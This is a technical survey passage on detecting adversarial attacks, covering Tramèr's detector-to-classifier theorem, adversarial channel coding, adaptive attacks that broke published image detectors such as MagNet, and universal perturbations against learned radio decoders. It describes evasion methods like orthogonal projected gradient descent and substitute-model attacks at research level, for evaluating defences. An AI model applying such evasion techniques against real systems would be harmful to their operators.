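Coding theorists have long known a version of this result, and Tramèr describes g as an analogue of minimum-distance decoding, in which the receiver picks the valid codeword nearest to what it received. A simple example is a code that repeats each bit five times, as 00000 or 11111. A receiver that accepts only those two words detects up to four flipped bits, because turning one word into the other takes five flips.

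With e = 4, the code can detect up to four flipped bits, and the construction can correct up to two. If the sender transmits 00000 and the attacker flips two bits, the receiver gets a word such as 01010. The detector raises an alarm, and the search finds 00000, the only accepted word within two flips, so g reads the bit correctly. If the attacker flips three bits, the receiver gets a word such as 01011. The plain detector would still raise an alarm, but the search finds 11111, so g reads the wrong bit.

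The closest codewords of the Hamming (7,4) code differ in three places, so the code can detect two errors or correct one. Each of its 16 codewords has seven neighbours one bit flip away, and together the codewords and their neighbours make up all 16 × 8 = 128 possible seven-bit words. A receiver that corrects single errors therefore has no words left to flag as suspicious, and it decodes every double error incorrectly without raising an alarm.

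The full factor of two requires clean signals to arrive exactly on their codewords. In the earlier example with noisy Hamming signals, the detector had to accept signals just past the midpoint between two codewords, so it did not increase the distance within which the receiver is guaranteed to be safe.

### From a classifier back to a detector

The construction also works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at e/2 into a detector. The detector runs the classifier on x̂, then searches within e/2 of x̂ for a point that the classifier labels differently. It raises an alarm if it finds such a point and otherwise outputs the classifier's label for x̂.

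Suppose an attacker moves x to x̂, up to e away, and the detector accepts a wrong label. Then every point within e/2 of x̂ has that wrong label, including the midpoint between x and x̂. But the midpoint is also within e/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust on x after all. This argument requires a midpoint, which always exists between signal amplitudes but may not exist between bit strings. For example, no string is halfway between two that differ in three places.

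The detector loses some clean accuracy because it accepts a clean input with the right label only if the classifier is robust on that input. Its clean accuracy can be as low as the classifier's robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores classifiers under a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack. In April 2026, its top CIFAR-10 entry was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The network labels 93.68% of clean images correctly, and 73.71% when the attacker can change each brightness value by up to 8/255 of the full range.

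If this network were converted into a detector for attacks at 16/255, it would raise false alarms on at least 20% of clean images. These are the images that the network labels correctly but that an attacker can make it mislabel.

### What published detectors implied

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10: a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. In 2022 most readers would have doubted the first claim, because the best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79%. By the theorem, the second claim implies the first, even though it sounds more modest.

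Classifiers have improved since then. The leaderboard's 73.71% is for attacks at 8/255, so it corresponds to a detector at 16/255 and can't be compared directly with the 90% example. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how halving the distance affects accuracy. It reports a small network that scored 84.6% on clean images, 68.9% at 4/255, 49.1% at 8/255 and 12.0% at 16/255. Going from 8/255 to 4/255 recovered 56% of the accuracy lost to the attack. If the leading network recovered the same share, it would reach about 85% at 4/255. This rough estimate suggests that the 90% detector would still be ahead of the best classifiers, but by a smaller margin than in 2022.

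Reported robustness scores for classifiers can also be too high. Amini and colleagues reported a record 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack for a modified version of the leading network, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still ranks it first based on that figure. RobustBench ranks it second, at 73.10%, because a stronger attack lowered its accuracy.

Tramèr then applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Most of the papers did not report robust risk with detection, so Tramèr added up each detector's false-alarm rate, miss rate and ordinary error rate and subtracted the total from 100%. This can count the same image twice, so the result tends to understate what the papers claimed. The table compares some of the results with the best classifier Tramèr knew of at half the distance.

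| Images | Detector's attack budget | Detector's claimed robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 4.2 in total | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 in total | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per value | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 10/255 per value | at least 76% | 30% |
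| ImageNet | 2/255 per value | at least 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | 26/255 per value | at least 7% | 5% |

A budget "in total" limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The claimed results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known at the time. Tramèr describes all twelve as far beyond the state of the art, although three exceeded it by seven percentage points or less. The two exceptions are the CIFAR-10 detector at 8/255 and the ImageNet detector at 2/255. Their claims could still be wrong, because the audit can only expose claims that are too good.

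One MNIST detector has a claimed robust accuracy of at least 74% against changes of up to 8.9 in total. The average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest picture of a different digit is much smaller than 8.9. An attacker with this budget could therefore usually replace the picture with a genuine picture of another digit, much like replacing one codeword with another, and no detector should flag a genuine picture.

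Most of the papers tested their detectors only on fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade detection. Attacks tailored to the detectors later broke several of them, beginning with those in Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, allow a fairer comparison. The best certified classifier in the audit achieved 39% at a distance of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. A certified detector achieved 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255, so it did about as well as the classifier did at half the distance.

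The audit is less persuasive if unlimited computing time at the moment of use would make robust classification easy, because g has that advantage. Tramèr argues that it probably wouldn't. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, can already achieve 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the lower accuracy on new images seems to come from a lack of data. Bartoldson and colleagues complicate this a little, since they beat the previous record by about three percentage points with more computing and more synthetic data, though they estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations. The audit therefore gives good reason to distrust a detector, but only an actual attack can show that the detector fails.

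### Which limits on classifiers carry over

If no classifier can achieve a robust risk below some level at distance e, then no detector can get below that level at distance 2e. Otherwise the construction would turn the detector into a classifier that cannot exist. (Tramèr's text gives the detector's distance as e/2, apparently by mistake, since the theorem gives 2e.)

In 2018, groups led by Ali Shafahi, Alhussein Fawzi and Saeed Mahloujifar used concentration of measure to prove limits on classifiers. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that holds a substantial share of the probability. Suppose clean inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions and are split equally between two classes, A and B. Any classifier must give one of the labels, say A, to at least half of the inputs. At least 97.7% of all inputs then lie within distance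 2 of the region labelled A, so an attacker can make the classifier mislabel at least 95% of the inputs in class B. A typical input has a length of about 55, so a perturbation of length 2 has 0.13% of its power, a PSR of −29 dB.

For a detector, the distance doubles to 4 and the PSR rises to −23 dB. At that level, for at least 95% of the inputs in one class, the detector either fails on the clean input or lets an attack through. The detector forces the attacker to use four times the power, but the attack is still very weak.

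Radio signals don't have to be spread out like this. A good encoder places its codewords far apart, so clean signals form small clusters with empty space between them, and the limit doesn't apply. The limit is more relevant to a DeepJSCC encoder, which maps a continuous range of images to a continuous range of signals.

The noise around a single codeword is Gaussian, however, which leads to a different limit. Mahloujifar's group started from the errors a classifier already makes on clean inputs, and the same reasoning works for a receiver with an alarm. Suppose noise alone causes an unflagged misread once in a million transmissions. An attacker who saw the noise first could cause one in at least half of all transmissions, with a push of 4.75 noise standard deviations. Over 256 samples, that is 9% of the noise energy. This is a worst case, because attackers on the air can't see the noise in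 advance. Long codes can also avoid the limit, because their rate of unflagged errors can fall exponentially with length, and the necessary push then grows along with the signal.

The theorem also extends two other statistical limits from robust classifiers to detectors at twice the distance. Schmidt and colleagues proved for one artificial task that robust classifiers need more training data than ordinary ones, and Tsipras and colleagues proved for another that robustness reduces accuracy on clean inputs. In practice, Bunzel found that 96 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or similar design.

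Hardness results about computing time do not carry over from robust classification to detection. Garg and colleagues, and separately Bubeck and colleagues, constructed tasks for which a robust classifier exists but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, would take an infeasible amount of computation to learn. A fast detector for such a task would imply only a slow classifier, so these results do not rule out fast detectors.

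Detection can be much quicker than correction. A receiver that shares a secret key with the sender can check a cryptographic tag in microseconds, but if 10 of 1,000 bits have changed, it might have to try about 10^23 combinations to find the original message.

### Channels with a hostile interferer

Information theorists were modelling attacks on communication links as arbitrarily varying channels decades before anyone described adversarial examples. In each use of such a channel, the sender chooses a symbol x, the attacker chooses a symbol s, and the receiver gets y with probability W(y|x, s). The attacker can change s from one use to the next, and its power is unlimited unless the model adds a limit.

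In 1988 Csiszár and Narayan settled when a receiver can decode reliably in spite of such an attacker, building on earlier work by Ahlswede. The answer depends on whether the channel is "symmetrizable". *Detecting Symmetrizability in Physical Systems* (2025) gives the condition, which is that the attacker has some random rule U for choosing s such that

Σₛ U(s|x′) W(y|x, s) = Σₛ U(s|x) W(y|x′, s) for all x, x′ and y

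Suppose the sender transmits x while the attacker imitates a sender transmitting x′. If swapping x and x′ leaves the distribution of the channel output unchanged, the receiver can't tell which of them is the real sender. *Compound Arbitrarily Varying Channels* (2021) states that, with a fixed encoder and no shared key, the sender can communicate at a positive rate if and only if the channel is not symmetrizable.

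If an attacker can flip any bit on a channel, they can pick a codeword and flip the bits where it has a 1. The receiver then gets the sum of two codewords and cannot tell which one the sender chose. This channel is symmetrizable, so reliable decoding is impossible. *The Arbitrarily Varying Channel with Colored Gaussian Noise* (2019) explains that a jammer cannot symmetrize a channel if its power limit is below the power needed to imitate the sender. On a link where signals add, an attacker who doesn't know the message needs to transmit a codeword at the sender's power, which is a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of 0 dB.

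An attacker who knows the codeword can confuse the decoder by pushing the signal halfway to an unrelated codeword, which takes a perturbation of −3 dB. To fool a detector as well, the attacker must push the signal all the way to that codeword, which takes +3 dB. The 6 dB difference is a factor of two in distance, the same factor as in Tramèr's theorem.

Kosut and Kliewer asked what changes if the receiver can also raise an alarm. They assumed that the sender and receiver share no key and that the attacker knows the code but nothing about the message. One symbol, s₀, stands for the absence of an attack. The channel is "overwritable" if the attacker has a random rule P such that

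Σₛ P(s|x′) W(y|x, s) = W(y|x′, s₀) for all x, x′ and y

A channel is overwritable if the attacker can make every sent symbol look exactly like an untouched x′, using the same rule whatever the sender transmitted. Authenticated communication is impossible over such a channel. Over any other channel, the sender can communicate at the full rate possible without an attacker, and in long blocks the receiver almost always decodes correctly or raises an alarm. Bakshi and colleagues restate this theorem in their work on attackers with a noisy view, and note that every overwritable channel is symmetrizable but some symmetrizable channels are not overwritable.

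The bit-flipping channel is symmetrizable but not overwritable. To produce a 0, the attacker has to flip a 1 but leave a 0 alone, so the attacker must know which one the sender transmitted. How much an alarm helps therefore depends on what the attacker knows. *Authentication over Arbitrarily Varying Channels with Causal Adversaries* (Bakshi, Dey and colleagues, 2026) analyses an attacker who sees each received symbol as it arrives. Together with the earlier theorems, its results give the following rates for authenticated communication over this channel.

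| What the attacker knows about the transmission | Fixed encoder | Randomised encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Full rate | Full rate |
| The symbols received so far | Zero | Full rate |
| Every symbol the sender transmits | Zero | Zero |

With a fixed encoder, an attacker who sees the received symbols can wait until those symbols narrow down the message, then predict and overwrite the rest of the codeword. The proof guarantees a success rate of only about 0.6% on a binary channel, but this rate doesn't shrink as blocks get longer, so no fixed code can make errors as rare as the designer wants.

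A randomised encoder can assign each message its own set of positions in the block, send 0 in those positions and send random bits everywhere else. To fake another message, the attacker has to turn random bits they can't predict into 0s, and the chance of success halves with each such bit. The sender can send the message itself with an ordinary code and use this scheme only for a short added tag, whose length grows with the logarithm of the message's length.

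### How well the theorem fits a communication link

Against an attacker who knows nothing about the transmission, an alarm raises the communication rate from zero to the full rate. This gain is far larger than Tramèr's factor of two, because the theorem assumes an attacker who knows x exactly. On a radio link, x would be the received signal including its noise, which an attacker on the air can't know in advance. The classifier g searches around the signal that actually arrived, noise included, and may find a point that no real attacker could have chosen deliberately. If the detector is robust only against perturbations chosen without knowledge of the noise, or only against universal perturbations, its guarantee doesn't cover that point and the proof fails.

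A detector on a radio link could therefore do better than the theorem suggests. The theorem applies much more directly to a corrupted agent that sends digital messages over a reliable link, because the agent knows its own message and faces no noise. The number of altered messages is a proper distance, so a detector that withstands any four corrupted senders yields a decoder that withstands any two. For example, five agents who report the same bit form the repetition code described earlier.

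Some attack budgets are not distances. Tramèr gives the example of an adversarial patch, a sticker-like attack limited to one connected area of a picture. Two small patches in opposite corners do not combine into one slightly larger patch, so the triangle inequality fails. It also fails for an attacker limited to a single short burst of interference. The proof also assumes that changes can be undone. On an optical link that signals by brightness, an attacker with a lamp can add light but not remove it. If every codeword has the same total brightness, a receiver without noise can detect any amount of added light, even when it can't work out the original message.

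For decoders that reconstruct images, an output can be counted as correct if its root-mean-square error is at most T. The first half of the theorem then holds unchanged, because its proof only needs every accepted signal within e of x to have a correct output. The converse becomes weaker. Given a decoder whose error stays within T for every perturbation up to e/2, the detector flags any signal that has a neighbour within e/2 whose decoded image differs from the signal's own by more than 2T. This detector accepts the clean signals on which the decoder is robust, but an accepted attack can produce an error of up to 3T, which is nine times the allowed squared error.

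Under this definition, robust detection also depends on the encoder. If the encoder gives two clearly different pictures signals less than e apart, the receiver has to accept both, so no detector can be robust at that distance.

A detector that pools many blocks can treat the whole run as one long input, and the theorem still applies, but a single unflagged misread anywhere in the run then counts as a failure. If the receiver can tolerate misreads in 1% of blocks, the same argument as for images gives a decoder that reads at least 99% of blocks correctly at half the distance.

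The distance now covers the entire run, so the attacker can choose how to distribute it across blocks. An average PSR of −20 dB over 10,000 blocks is enough to attack 100 of them at 0 dB, where the perturbation has as much power as the signal. A pooled power measurement might miss this, so a receiver would need to check individual blocks as well.

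## Image detectors tested by attackers who knew the defence

Researchers have been attacking detectors for image classifiers since 2017, producing the longest experimental record of whether attackers can find the blind spots that the theory predicts. The set-up resembles a learned receiver because one network gives an answer and a detector decides whether to trust it. Nearly all of the results are historical, dating from before 2025, but they explain how researchers came to test detectors the way they do.

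### One search with two goals

An adaptive attack on a classifier with a detector has to get both a wrong label and a low detector score from the same altered image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) specifies that such an attack comes after the designers have fixed every detail of the defence. The usual method combines both goals into one number and looks for the altered image x′, within the attack budget, that makes it smallest:

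L(x′, t) + λ·g(x′)

L is small when the classifier gives x′ the wrong label t, g is the detector's score, and λ sets the weight given to g. The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the total fastest. If a step goes outside the budget, the search moves back inside it.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this search often stalls. If λ is too large, the search keeps lowering a detector score that is already low enough to evade detection, while the classifier still gives the right label. If λ is too small, it keeps changing an input that already fools the classifier, while the detector still flags it. They call this "perturbation waste" because the attacker uses up some of the limited perturbation on a goal already met. The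 right λ can also change during the search, so that no fixed value works. The two goals may also conflict, so that each step undoes the one before.

They work only on the goal that is still unmet, and remove from each step the part that would affect the other goal. Suppose the direction that favours the wrong label and the direction that lowers the detector's score are 127 degrees apart. A step of length 1 towards the wrong label then undoes 0.6 of a step against the detector. Removing the conflicting part keeps 64% of the progress towards the wrong label and, for small steps, leaves the detector's score unchanged. At 180 degrees, nothing would remain of the step, and the search could make no progress.

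An attack can therefore stall because the detector is good or because the attacker's search is bad. Both causes can produce the same results in a table, and designers have repeatedly confused them.

### Ten detectors in 2017

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second network trained on clean and attacked images. Three used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by the directions in which it varies most. Two compared statistical distributions, and two checked whether the label stayed the same after blurring the image or randomly changing the network. The test images were handwritten digits from MNIST and small colour pictures from CIFAR-10.

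The study considered three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the parameters and the training data.

None of the ten detectors withstood the perfect-knowledge attacker, so we compare them by how much more the attacker had to change the image. The table gives the Euclidean length of the change for the five detectors that made the most difference. The last column converts this to extra perturbation power, the relevant measure for a radio link.

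| What the detector examines | Images | Distance without detector | Distance with detector | Extra power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image, through an added "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 0.8 dB |
| The image, through a separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 1.0 dB |
| The classifier's inner layers, through a separate network | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 2.6 dB |
| How typical the last hidden layer's values are | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 5.4 dB |
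| Whether the output is stable when random units are switched off | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 5.1 dB |
| The same | CIFAR-10 | about a fifth of 1.1 | 1.1 | about 14 dB |

The other five detectors did worse. Blurring the image did not make attacks harder. A network that used only an image's main components was easier to fool than an undefended one. A detector based on the minor components worked on MNIST only because the attacks happened to brighten border pixels that are almost always black in real digits. Another, which applied PCA to the network's inner layers, caught 62% of attacks on MNIST at a false-alarm rate of 37%, although those attacks weren't designed to evade it.

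The last of the five compared whole sets of images instead of single ones. It found no significant difference between clean images and a set of 100 attacked digits, or even 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images, although these attackers weren't trying to avoid detection either. Pooling many blocks should in principle help a receiver, but only if the test measures something the attack changes.

Of the ten detectors, the one that scored how typical the hidden values were is the most similar to a likelihood-based detector at a receiver. It failed completely on CIFAR-10, where it scored the attacked picture as more typical than the original in 80% of cases, again without the attacker trying to make it do so.

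The most effective detector, shown in the last two rows, used randomness. It runs the classifier many times with different units switched off and flags images whose outputs vary. Judged by Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack alone, it would have seemed fairly robust, since it still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced the attack's failure to its objective, whose size varied too much for any single weighting to work. They then changed the objective to fooling many fixed copies of the network at once, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. They still considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, because attacking it was nearly as hard with full knowledge of the defence as without.

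In the limited-knowledge test on MNIST, the attacker trained a substitute network on half of the data and attacked a network trained on the other half. With no detector, having to use a substitute raised the average distance from 2.05 to 5.1, which is about 8 dB more power. Adding the "adversarial" class raised it only to 5.3, or another 0.3 dB. Keeping the classifier's parameters secret therefore hindered the attacker far more than the detector did, though the attack still succeeded 98% of the time.

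### MagNet, a detector that learned only from normal images

Most of those detectors needed examples of attacks or were built around known characteristics of attacks. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) proposed a defence that learns only from normal images, which makes it the most similar to a receiver's detector trained only on normal data. It rejects images with a high reconstruction error. Images that pass then go through an autoencoder, which is meant to bring them closer to normal images before the classifier labels them.

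Meng and Chen accepted that their defence would not stop an attacker who knew all its parameters, and every attack in their white-box test fooled it. They aimed to stop a weaker attacker, who knows the classifier but not the autoencoders. The defender trains several autoencoders and picks one at random for each image, keeping the choice secret like a cipher's key. This random choice raised accuracy to 80% against an attack that had reduced it to zero in the white-box test.

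Carlini and Wagner (2017) responded within months in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They trained their own 32 autoencoders and looked for image changes that fooled all of them at once. They used a stricter threshold than the defender's, flagging 1% of normal images instead of 0.1%, to leave a margin for differences between the two sets of networks. The altered images fooled the real defence 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average distance between original and altered images rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10, which are increases in power of 2.7 and 3.5 dB.

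A secret choice among similar autoencoders is a poor key because autoencoders trained on similar data miss most of the same attacks, whereas knowing other cryptographic keys doesn't help an attacker guess the secret one. An attacker may not need to know about the defence. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet was less effective against unaware attackers who limited the sum of the pixel changes instead of their Euclidean length.

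*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) attacked several combinations of different detectors and found them little harder to beat than the individual detectors.

### Retraining the detector after each attack

If a detector fails against a new attack, the designer can add that attack to the training data and retrain the detector. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, tested how well this works, starting with a detector that Kevin Roth's group had published the same year. Adding noise to an attacked image tends to shift the classifier's logits (its raw scores for each label, before conversion to probabilities) back towards the true label, and the detector looks for this shift.

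In the retest on CIFAR-10, with a suitable amount of noise, the detector caught 96.6% of ordinary attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Hosseini and colleagues then averaged the logits of genuine images of each class, with and without noise, and altered other images until their logits matched those averages. The detector caught at most 2.2% of these altered images, even at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

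A new detector, trained on these imitations, caught 62.7% of them. The attackers then optimised their images to evade this detector too, and it caught 1.7% of the next batch. The researchers repeated the cycle for 25 rounds, each with 1,000 newly attacked images and 1,000 normal ones. The final detector caught 83.1% of the original imitations but only 2.9% of attacks aimed at it, which was below its 5% false-alarm rate on normal images.

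This is strong evidence against using logits for detection, but weaker evidence against retraining in general. The detector was a small network that took only 20 numbers per image as input. An attacker who controls thousands of pixel values has plenty of freedom to set those 20 numbers to values that look normal. A detector that sees the whole image, or one that also examines the raw signal at a receiver, leaves the attacker less freedom.

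### When designers ran adaptive attacks themselves

By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, some of them detectors, and got past them all using existing techniques. The designers had mostly used attacks that were too complicated or aimed at slightly the wrong goal.

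One detector flagged images whose labels were unstable under noise or which were too far from the boundary with another class. Its designers had tested it with an attack whose objective had four parts. Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any search could satisfy all four, and used a much simpler attack. They generated an image that the classifier confidently mislabelled, then moved it back towards the original until it passed both checks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the attacks.

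Another of the thirteen defences was randomised, and it mislabelled the same unaltered digit on 5% to 10% of repeated attempts. An attacker could therefore resubmit an image until the defence failed. A receiver that requests a retransmission after each alarm may give an attacker the same opportunity if its detector is random.

One defence weakened under a stronger attack but didn't collapse. It had one detector for each class, trained on attacked images, and its designers had tested it carefully. But their attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors when it only needed to fool one. Tramèr and colleagues corrected this. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, accuracy under attack then fell from 30% to 11% for one version and from 55% to 37% for the other. They doubted that a better attack would lower these figures much further. Training against attacks had apparently made the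 defence somewhat robust, although even the better version did worse than an ordinary classifier trained on attacked images.

They also warned against using their attacks as a standard test, because for any given attack, a designer can build a defence that stops it but is still weak against others. Bryniarski and colleagues confirmed this a year later with four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The detectors' designers had reported attack success rates of 2% to 13%. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the improved search succeeded against each detector at least 83% of the time with changes of up to 0.01 of the brightness range, and every time with changes of up to 8/255. Even when the detectors rejected half of all normal images, the best attack on each still succeeded at least 62% of the time at 8/255.

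### A detector that seems to hold

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) give the strongest reply in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*. They leave the classifier unchanged and train only the detector, using attacks that target both networks. For every batch of training images, they run Bryniarski and colleagues' search against the current detector and train it to flag the results. They tried six network designs on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 50 classes from ImageNet, with pixel changes of up to 16/255.

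At a false-alarm rate of 5%, adaptive attacks succeeded on average 84% to 99% of the time before this training, depending on the images and the version of the search. Afterwards, the averages were between 0% and 2%, and the highest single success rate was 6%. Detectors trained alongside one classifier also protected others. These detectors examine the entire image rather than 20 logits, so the result doesn't contradict the failure Hosseini and colleagues reported.

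There are several reasons to doubt that the detectors are this strong, though. By Tramèr's theorem, a detector that works at 16/255 implies a classifier that works at 8/255. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers labels 93.4% of clean images correctly, so 5% false alarms and almost no successful attacks would imply a robust accuracy of at least 88%. That is more than 14 percentage points above the 73.71% of the leading classifier on RobustBench, which would be an extraordinary advance.

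Attacks also generally succeeded less often as the budget grew, and at some budgets they succeeded up to 17% of the time. A good search can't do worse with a larger budget, because an attacker who may make large changes can also make small ones. The search probably made large changes that the detectors had learned to recognise and missed the small ones that would have worked. Its steps were also coarse, since each could change a brightness value by 0.03, nearly half of the full budget of 16/255.

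Lapid and colleagues take it as a sign of robustness that the attacker's loss now levels off at values far higher than before. It could equally mean that the gradients no longer guide the attacker's search. In another of the thirteen defences from 2020, the gradients were accurate only over tiny distances. Attackers averaged them over thousands of random nearby points and reduced the defence's accuracy to zero.

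All of these figures come from the designers' own tests with three gradient-based attacks. A more convincing test would be run by another group and use finer steps, many random starting points, attacks that don't need gradients, and images whose internal features match those of genuine ones. The detectors are the best counterexample on record, but they remain a tentative one until they pass such a test.

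### Testing defences with AI agents

Such retests take skilled people a good deal of time, and Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could do them properly. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how close AI agents have come. An agent receives a paper and its code and has to produce images that defeat the defence. A program then measures the classifier's accuracy on those images.

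The benchmark has 75 defences, and detectors are one of the common types. Researchers' original code, or other people's versions of it, makes up 51 of the 75, and the other 24 are tidy rewrites from a self-study course. The agent that did best on the real code defeated 21% of those defences and 54% of the course exercises. Another agent defeated 13% of the real defences and 75% of the exercises. Much of the difficulty of the real defences evidently came from their messy code.

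Those agents ran on models from early 2025 or before. AI agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so the figures are probably far too low for 2026. If agents can now do most of this work, a designer can use them to attack a detector in many different ways before publishing it, and an attacker who has the code can use them in the same way.

Many claims also go unchecked because other researchers can't run the code, and a detector may keep its good reputation only for that reason. For the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitably varied papers with public code, but after a few hours' work on each they could run the defences from only 46.

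### What carries over to a receiver

A corrupted sender knows its own message and can change any part of it, so it is in nearly the same position as an image attacker. The results for image detectors are therefore a fair guide to how well a detector that checks each message separately would work, and they are discouraging. They are of little use for assessing defences that compare several senders, because image detectors have no messages from neighbouring agents to compare.

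Every attack in this section started from a known image and tailored the change to it. A radio attacker rarely knows the signal and the channel well enough for that, so one perturbation has to cause a misread and keep the detector's score low across many messages and channel states. The closest parallel among image detectors is the one with random units switched off, which forced the attacker to find changes that worked on many versions of a network. This raised the perturbation power needed by about 5 dB on MNIST and 14 dB on CIFAR-10. Those figures don't transfer to radio, but a radio attacker who can't predict the signal or channel probably also needs more power.

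Image attacks can also succeed at very low power. A change of length 0.45, enough to beat MagNet on CIFAR-10, has a PSR of about −36 dB if a typical brightness value is half of the maximum. On MNIST, where the digits are simple and quite distinct, the change of 2.25 has a PSR of about −12 dB. A short radio code with 16 well-separated messages is probably more like MNIST, and a DeepJSCC system that sends detailed pictures is probably more like CIFAR-10. If so, the CIFAR-10 results exaggerate the danger to short codes.

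Limits on what the attacker knows are less reassuring. Attackers defeated MagNet without knowing its parameters because they could train similar autoencoders on similar images. Anyone within range can likewise record normal transmissions and train a detector on them, though training a substitute decoder also requires knowing or guessing what the sender meant. The same testing method applies in full to receivers. A claim that a receiver's detector stops attacks means little unless the attack's objective included that detector and someone checked that the search for an attack had not stalled.

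## Simulated attacks and detectors on learned radio links

A radio attacker usually has to choose a perturbation before knowing which message it will affect. Sadeghi and Larsson found in simulation that this limits the attacker less than one might expect, at least against a small radio autoencoder. They attacked a (7,4) system like O'Shea and Hoydis's, except that each of its seven channel uses carries two real numbers, one for each component of the radio wave, so the receiver gets 14 values per block.

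### One perturbation for every message

Sadeghi and Larsson looked for a universal perturbation, a single list of 14 values that would make the decoder fail whatever the sender transmitted. They drew messages at random, found a small change that would make the decoder misread each one, and combined these changes within a power limit. Even weak universal perturbations raised the block error rate, the share of blocks that the receiver misreads, by orders of magnitude. They also did more damage than jamming, in which the attacker transmits Gaussian noise of the same power.

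That attacker knew the decoder's parameters and had perfect timing. Sadeghi and Larsson also tested an attacker with neither. They designed the perturbation on a fully connected autoencoder, shifted it randomly in time and used it against a convolutional one. The perturbation still did more damage than jamming, and they saw the same trend with ten differently trained models.

They also tried this perturbation on the classical Hamming code. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −6 dB, a quarter of the signal's power, it did about as much damage as jamming. But they had designed it for an autoencoder, so the test doesn't show how well the Hamming code would withstand an attack aimed at it. At the same PSR, an attacker who knew the codeword could push it 77% of the way to the nearest decision boundary. The code's resilience in this test was therefore partly due to the attacker not knowing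 the codeword.

The most recent attack of this kind uses an evolutionary search instead of gradients. In *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026) keep a population of candidate perturbations, score each by how many simulated blocks it spoils, and recombine the best. When the attacker had full knowledge of a (7,4) decoder and the PSR was −2 dB, the perturbation spoiled about 20% of blocks under moderate noise, while jamming spoiled 0.9%. On a smaller system that sends 3 bits in five channel uses, the perturbation spoiled about 0.1% of blocks at −6 dB, and jamming about 0.001%.

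The attack is much weaker when the attacker doesn't know the decoder. Ho and colleagues tested one perturbation, at −6 dB, on four decoders it had not been designed for. At an Eb/N0 (energy per bit divided by noise density) of 4 dB, the error rate rose from about 2.5% to between 7.4% and 8.7%. In another black-box test at the same Eb/N0, their best method caused errors in 12.45% of blocks, and Sadeghi and Larsson's in 12.42%. The gap was wider on a cleaner link, with 1.4% against 0.8% at 14 dB.

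An attacker could also easily overestimate such a perturbation. In one set of runs, the winning perturbation spoiled an estimated 68% of blocks by the search's own score, but 24% when tested with fresh noise. The attack still worked under simulated fading, timing errors and frequency errors, but weakened when the attacker's signal had further to travel. Ho and colleagues left detection and hardware tests to future work, though other researchers have tried an attack called Magmaw on real radios.

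### Early detectors: power peaks and class probabilities

Some of the first detectors for radio attacks protected a different kind of network, one that identifies a signal's modulation, which is the way a transmitter represents bits by the phase and amplitude of a wave. In *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019) defended a jammer's classifier against a transmitter that disguises its modulation to escape jamming. Because the attacker is the transmitter, it knows its own signal exactly. A simple one-step attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to 48%. Retraining on attacked signals raised accuracy under attack to 77%.

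One study tested two statistics that might reveal the attack. The first is the peak-to-average power ratio, a signal's highest momentary power divided by its mean power, which has a characteristic spread of values for each modulation. The second is how evenly the classifier divides its probability among the possible modulations. The classifier is usually confident about clean signals, but the attacked ones produced a wide range of probabilities.

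Neither statistic is very informative about a single input, so they compared whole sets with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The result is a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same source. The table gives p-values for the four modulations they used, which have 2, 4, 8 and 16 symbols.

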